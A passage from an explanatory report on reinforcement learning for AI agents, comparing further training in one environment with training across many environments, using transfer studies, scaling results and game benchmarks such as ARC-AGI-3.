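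A training failure gives more direct evidence that written reasoning matters. In self-play, one side often has an advantage, as the first player does in tic-tac-toe. Liu and colleagues therefore train the model on $R-b$, where $R$ is the reward and $b$ is a running average of rewards for that game and side. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters per response to almost none, and its general reasoning score fell from 44% to 40%. With the correction, the model kept writing out its reasoning, and the score rose from 40% to 47%.

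*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) found transfer to much harder mathematics. It trained a seven-billion-parameter model only on logic puzzles, first with supervised training and then with RL. On a difficult set of olympiad-style problems, the share the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. Rewarding unusual reasoning steps added another 7 points, because ordinary RL had made the model's reasoning less varied. The 20-point gain includes the supervised stage, so RL accounts for only part of it. Still, a gain at 32 attempts is harder than a gain at one to explain as the model solving more reliably what it could already solve.

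Reusable habits would also explain why transfer has been uneven. A habit of checking helps a model that already knows the relevant facts and methods, so it raises scores on familiar mathematics but does much less for a new kind of puzzle that needs its own procedure. One could test this by instructing the base model to work by cases and check its answers. If the instruction alone produces most of the gain, the training taught the model when to use a habit it already had. Such training would still be useful, but it would stop helping once the model used the habit whenever appropriate.

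The largest models may already be past that point. None of the controlled experiments here trained a model with more than 32 billion parameters, and the largest gains from games came in base models that had not yet learned to reason at length. In Liu and colleagues' study, the model that had already learned to do so gained 1.4 points. A leading commercial model has had far more reasoning training than that model, so a developer who expects a game to improve it by ten points is relying on results from models that started with much less.

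## Decide between more training in one environment and more environments

A developer with another 20,000 GPU-hours can use them to train the agent further in its current environment or to train it in a new one. The choice depends on the marginal gain, the improvement those extra hours would bring. The agent's total progress so far predicts this gain poorly.

### What the next 20,000 hours buy

On the example sigmoid curve from the section on projection, doubling the agent's training from 20,000 to 40,000 GPU-hours raises its pass rate by 0.028. If 8% of that gain carries over to other environments, as it did for Xi and colleagues' larger model, the pass rate there rises by about 0.002. Training for the additional 20,000 GPU-hours in a second environment with the same curve would instead raise the agent's pass rate in that environment from 0.30 to 0.548.

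| Where the next 20,000 GPU-hours go | Gain in the first environment | Gain in the second | Gain in any other |
|---|---|---|---|
| First environment | 0.028 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Second environment | At most 0.020 | 0.248 | 0.020 |

This comparison assumes that both environments have the same curve, that carry-over stays at 8%, that training in the second environment doesn't reduce skill in the first, and that the second environment costs nothing to build.

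The constant 8% probably overstates the value of the first option. When Liu and colleagues doubled the length of an agent's Sokoban training, it kept improving at Sokoban but did not improve elsewhere, so the carry-over from late practice may be close to zero. The assumption of no damage is riskier for the second option. Xi and colleagues' agents lost only about 2 points in their first environment after moving to another, but one of the Llama models in the Meta study lost 19 points in WebShop.

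The second environment needs only about 490 GPU-hours of training to match the 0.028 gain available from more training in the first. A developer could therefore spend the equivalent of about 19,500 GPU-hours on building the second environment, or $39,000 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, and still break even.

That calculation values a point equally in both environments, which is wrong for many businesses. Since 0.248 is about nine times 0.028, more training in the first environment is better if a point there is worth more than about nine times a point in the second. An agent that does 95% of its work in one shop should keep training there, at least on this curve.

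Spreading the budget over many environments can also go too far. Suppose the developer divides the 20,000 hours among 40 new environments, with 500 hours in each. On the example curve, whose steepness $B$ is 1, each pass rate rises by 0.028, and the gains add up to 1.13. But with $B = 1.9$, which is typical of Khatri and colleagues' larger runs, the curve starts so slowly that each environment gains only 0.004. The total is then about 0.15, while putting all the hours into one new environment would add 0.29. (The early part of these curves is uncertain, because Khatri and colleagues left it out of their fits.)

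### What variety did for earlier agents

Carry-over is a fixed number in the illustration, but more varied training may raise it. Researchers first measured this with video games whose levels a program can generate.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced a platform game called CoinRun and trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. Agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels did much worse on new levels than on practised ones, and a gap remained even at 16,000. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games with procedurally generated levels. In some of the games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to do about as well on new levels as on practised ones. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding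 levels also improved scores on the training levels.

Performing well on new levels of the same game is near transfer. DeepMind's XLand varied the goals and rules as well as the map. According to *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on about 3.4 million tasks, drawn from some 700,000 games in 4,000 simulated worlds. These agents earned at least some reward on nearly every generated test task. With 30 minutes of further training, they also learned some complex new tasks that agents starting from scratch could not learn at all.

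AdA, DeepMind's later agent, could work out a new task within a few attempts without updating its weights. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind reported that agents adapted better after training on a pool of 25 billion tasks than on a pool of 200 million. But all of those tasks used the same simulated body, controls and physics. The result therefore shows what task variety within one simulator can achieve, but it is little evidence of how well the agent would perform in a web shop.

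### When variety slows learning

DeepMind's main tests of AdA measured adaptation with fixed weights. An agent that has to keep training may respond differently to variety. Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) found this in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, using a grid world called Banyan. The agent carries objects around a map and combines or transforms them to make a goal object. It sees the map and the goal but has to learn the recipe. The researchers can vary the maps, objects and recipe structures separately.

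The more maps, objects or recipe structures the agent had practised with, the less its success rate fell when a single change of task set replaced them with new ones.

Seth and colleagues then trained agents on ten sets of tasks in a row, with up to $n$ maps and $n$ recipe structures in each set. With $n = 16$, the success rate at the end of each set rose from about 0.69 on the first to 0.94 on the tenth. With $n = 256$, the agents started each new set at about the level they had reached on the previous one but hardly improved. They finished the third set at 0.79 and the tenth at 0.81.

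Those agents were still learning something. Their success rate on the first set rose from 0.77 to 0.93 over the whole sequence, although they never practised it again. Seth and colleagues conclude that the network kept refining what all the tasks had in common and learned little that was specific to the current set. Larger networks, a transformer, replay of old tasks and continual backpropagation (the remedy for lost plasticity) all failed to restore the improvement. The same pattern appeared in Kinetix, a physics simulation.

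Most of the ten-set experiments used only three runs per setting, in domains far simpler than office software. The result matters most to a developer who plans to adapt an agent repeatedly after broad training. If the agent's weights will stay fixed, the better transfer at each change is more relevant.

### More environments for language models

Several studies have varied the number of environments used to train language models. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, wrote 400 small environments by hand. Each is a program that generates problems of one kind, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, and checks the answers. Each has its own difficulty level, which goes up by one whenever the model solves at least 90% of the hardest current problems.

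They trained four models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of these environments, using the same training set-up each time, and tested them on 50 others. Training on more environments raised all four models' accuracy on the held-out ones. A shortage of practice problems can't explain this, because even one environment can generate as many as the model needs.

Zeng and colleagues also compared old and new environments on the ProRL model, which had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of RL. Training it for about 1,100 GPU-hours in the 400 new environments raised its average on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the original training for another 3,600 GPU-hours instead raised it by 0.49 points. Per GPU-hour, the new environments improved the average more than 20 times as much.

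That ratio combines several effects. The original training already covered about 136,000 problems in five fields, so the experiment compares two broad mixtures. The new environments also adjusted their difficulty to the model, and in a separate test they worked less well without this adjustment. The experiment does show that a model can plateau on one collection of problems before it reaches its limit.

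He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, separated the number of environments from the number of tasks and from the number of attempts at each task. They measured performance as $L = -\log p$, where $p$ is the success rate on held-out tests, and fitted

$$L(D) = L_\infty + K D^{-\alpha}$$

where $D$ is the quantity they varied and $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain however large $D$ became. Doubling $D$ multiplies the removable part of the loss by $2^{-\alpha}$, so a larger exponent $\alpha$ means a larger gain from each doubling. They distinguished new worlds, such as a different software repository, app or website, from new variants of the tools and rules within a world.

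| What doubles | Exponent $\alpha$ | Removable loss eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 0.44 | 26% |
| Variants within a world | 0.28 | 18% |
| Tasks | 0.24–0.27 | 15–17% |
| Attempts at each task | 0.11 | 7% |

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment with a fixed total of 64 programming environments. When these were 64 variants of one repository, the agent succeeded on 18.0% of tasks in repositories it had never seen. With eight variants of each of eight repositories, and the same amount of training, it succeeded on 26.1%. In mathematics and coding, adding tasks also brought almost no improvement while the number of environments was small. A developer who keeps writing new tasks for the same few environments may therefore see little improvement in other environments.

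He et al. estimate that new worlds give the most improvement per dollar only if each costs less than about $40, including the cost of running it. They think a repository with working tests plausibly costs more. Automatically generated environments cost them about $4 each, but these were mostly new variants rather than new worlds. New variants improved performance about as much as new tasks did and cost 23 times as much. More attempts at the same tasks gave the least improvement per dollar at every price they considered.

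They also derive a rule for dividing a growing budget, in which the number of environments grows fastest. The rule doesn't follow from their printed equations. With their linear costs, the best amount of each ingredient is proportional to $\lambda^{-1/(1+\alpha)}$, where $\lambda$ is the improvement from one more unit of budget, which shrinks as the budget grows. With the exponents measured in mathematics and coding, the power $1/(1+\alpha)$ is 0.71 for environments, 0.79 for tasks and 0.90 for attempts. The number of attempts should therefore grow fastest, because the gains from an ingredient shrink faster when its curve is steeper.

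The test runs don't depend on the derivation. At the largest budget, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with 500 environments, 9,800 tasks and 30 attempts reached 51.3%. Using almost all of the same budget for attempts gave 42.9%. At small budgets, results differed by about one percentage point across the ways of dividing the budget.

The gains from adding environments shrink as the number grows. *Agent-World* (2026), from Renmin University of China and ByteDance, built 1,978 environments from real databases and tools. The average score on four tool-use tests rose from 18.4% for the untrained model to 38.5% after training in all of them. The score rose most between 10 and 500 environments and more slowly after that. The total rise includes the benefit of having any training at all, and about half of the rise came from a single web-search test, where the score went from 7% to 47%.

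*EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns, on a test of tool use in long conversations. Its evidence is weaker because it compares 50, 75 and 85 environments, and the last step adds only ten.

The choice of environments can matter as much as the number. *EnvHarness* (2026) compared equal numbers of environments from three sources for programming agents. Environments aimed at the agent's weaknesses helped more than unmodified or automatically generated ones, though the agent learned by collecting written skills, without any change to its weights. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a model trained on 20,000 artificial problems from four environments did better on mathematics than one trained on 25,000 real programming problems. The difference could be due to the variety or the kind of problem, since both changed.

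These studies agree that variety helps on held-out tests, but most of their tests resemble the training. Zeng and colleagues' 50 held-out environments come from the same hand-written collection as the other 350, and *Agent-World* both trains and tests agents on using software tools. The studies are good evidence for adding variety within a field, but weaker evidence that enough variety produces an agent that can do anything.

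### The laboratories' bet

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel describes AI laboratories' bet that training on millions of checkable tasks across thousands of environments will produce general problem-solving ability. An agent trained this way would learn to keep working on a vague task for weeks despite errors and setbacks.

People who expect this to work accept that models need far more practice than people do, but they point out that a developer pays for the training once and then uses the model in billions of sessions. A model with fixed weights can't learn on the job as an employee does, but they argue that it may not need to if six months of experience fit into the text it can read at once. They also note that larger models and more data solved problems in language processing that once looked fundamental. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*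 (2026), a position paper, argues that an agent learns to adapt to new rules only if the rules change during its training, which doesn't happen with more experience in a fixed environment.

Patel objects that much valuable work can't be replayed many times in parallel. He blames this for much of the slow progress in computer use, such as ordering a product or filing a tax return, even though a program can easily check the result. He expects AI systems to build good copies of websites once they program well enough. Those copies would not help with winning an election or running a company, where one attempt takes months or years and nobody can rerun it with a single decision changed.

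Nathan Lambert raises a similar problem in Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*. RL generally needs many tries at a problem, but the harder the problem, the less often that many tries are possible. He suspects that agents that do long research tasks learned the component skills on shorter ones. But he notes that simple rewards for correct answers worked in mathematics and programming after many researchers expected to need step-by-step grading, so the same could happen again.

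Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months, doubts that developers can write graders for most work. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* quotes his argument that even with a record of one good way to do a job, it is hard to know whether the alternatives would have worked. RL needs that information because it learns by comparing attempts. Ho thinks labs will have to spend more than $100 billion on data for particular kinds of work. The problem he describes is real, but he now sells such data and so has an interest in the forecast.

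If Ho is right, more environments will be expensive to build in the fields where they matter most. Zeng and colleagues wrote their 400 environments by hand because the best models of 2025 could not do it reliably. A year later, He and colleagues used generated environments and found that these kept helping until there were about nine for every real one. This suggests that generation is improving for software tools, whose behaviour a computer can check at every step, but a computer can't check what happens in a courtroom or sales meeting in the same way.

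### Unseen games as a test of breadth

Games that an agent has never played can test the bet. Julian Togelius of New York University and his colleagues argue that AI's famous victories came from systems each built for a single game, and that a language model facing an unfamiliar game will almost certainly fail. According to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, they propose that a general player should be able to win the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without earlier training on them and in about the playing time a person needs. They consider this far out of reach, and NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* presents their argument as a reason to think human-level AI remains distant.

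Togelius had earlier evidence for this from *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), which he worked on. In it, GPT-4o-mini failed most of 540 levels from 118 simple games. But GPT-4o-mini was a small model even then, and results on unfamiliar games have changed quickly since.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of short, turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. An agent's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that it finished half the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, keeps the games it uses for official scores private.

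The April revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives 0.50% as the best score at the March launch, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation's results page *Claude Opus 5* records 30.16% in July, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, gives 62.7% for Astra.

On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, the program that passes the game to the model and the model's actions back to the game. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. The higher score used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model can see during a long game. The weights were the same in both tests, so the 37-point difference didn't come from extra training. Someone who compared the March score with the 99.9% would attribute to learning some of the improvement that came from the harness. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable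 Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes varying the harness during training too, so that an agent's skill depends less on any one harness.

The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% refutes the claim that language models almost always fail at unfamiliar games, at least for small turn-based ones. Togelius's harder test is still open. Commercial games can take dozens of hours, often require fast reactions, and may have no clear goal. The ARC games leave out most of these difficulties.

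We can't tell from the scores whether breadth caused the improvement, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training mixtures. The newer models may have trained in many more environments, but they may also have had better base models, longer memories or practice on games designed to resemble the foundation's public examples. If they practiced on such games, the improvement would be near transfer. Separating these causes would require training copies of one large base model on different numbers of environments, with equal computation and no ARC-like games, and then testing each copy with the same harness. Zeng and colleagues ran a similar experiment with small models and reasoning puzzles, but nobody has published one for a model of Astra's size.

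### When narrow training is the better choice

Transfer has no value to a developer whose agent will only ever work in the environment where it trains. A Go program only needs to play Go, and a theorem prover that works with one proof checker doesn't need household skills. The developer can weigh the cost of more training against the value of a higher score in that environment and ignore the held-out gain.

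More training in one environment also makes sense while the agent is still improving quickly. AlphaGo Zero had room to improve at Go for 40 days, and a theorem prover with a large stock of unproved statements may have room for longer. The web shop agent had already reached 87 out of 100, so it has much less. Adjusting the difficulty can keep an environment useful for longer. When Zeng and colleagues trained a model only on sorting lists or multiplying numbers, it soon stopped learning from a fixed range of easy problems, while a range that moved with the model's ability kept supplying useful ones.

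A shortage of good alternatives is another reason to keep training in one environment. The only other environments may have unreliable graders. If their graders are reliable but the environments are expensive, the break-even calculation shows how much a developer can afford to pay for them. With a small budget, an agent may get past the slow start of the curve in only one environment.

Keeping a separate agent for each job can take fewer resources than making one agent good at everything, if the jobs are easy to tell apart. It also avoids the losses the Meta study found when a model trained in one environment after another. If one agent must do several known jobs, though, Xi and colleagues' mixed-training results suggest that training on all of them together works about as well as training on them in turn.

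A developer who is still unsure can run a small trial before committing the whole budget. They would train one copy of the current agent for 1,000 more GPU-hours in the old environment and another copy for 1,000 GPU-hours in a few new ones, then test both on the tasks customers will bring, including some from environments neither copy has trained in. Scores in new environments can be slow to rise, so the trial should last at least until they start to. A tie after a very short trial is weak evidence for staying with the old environment.
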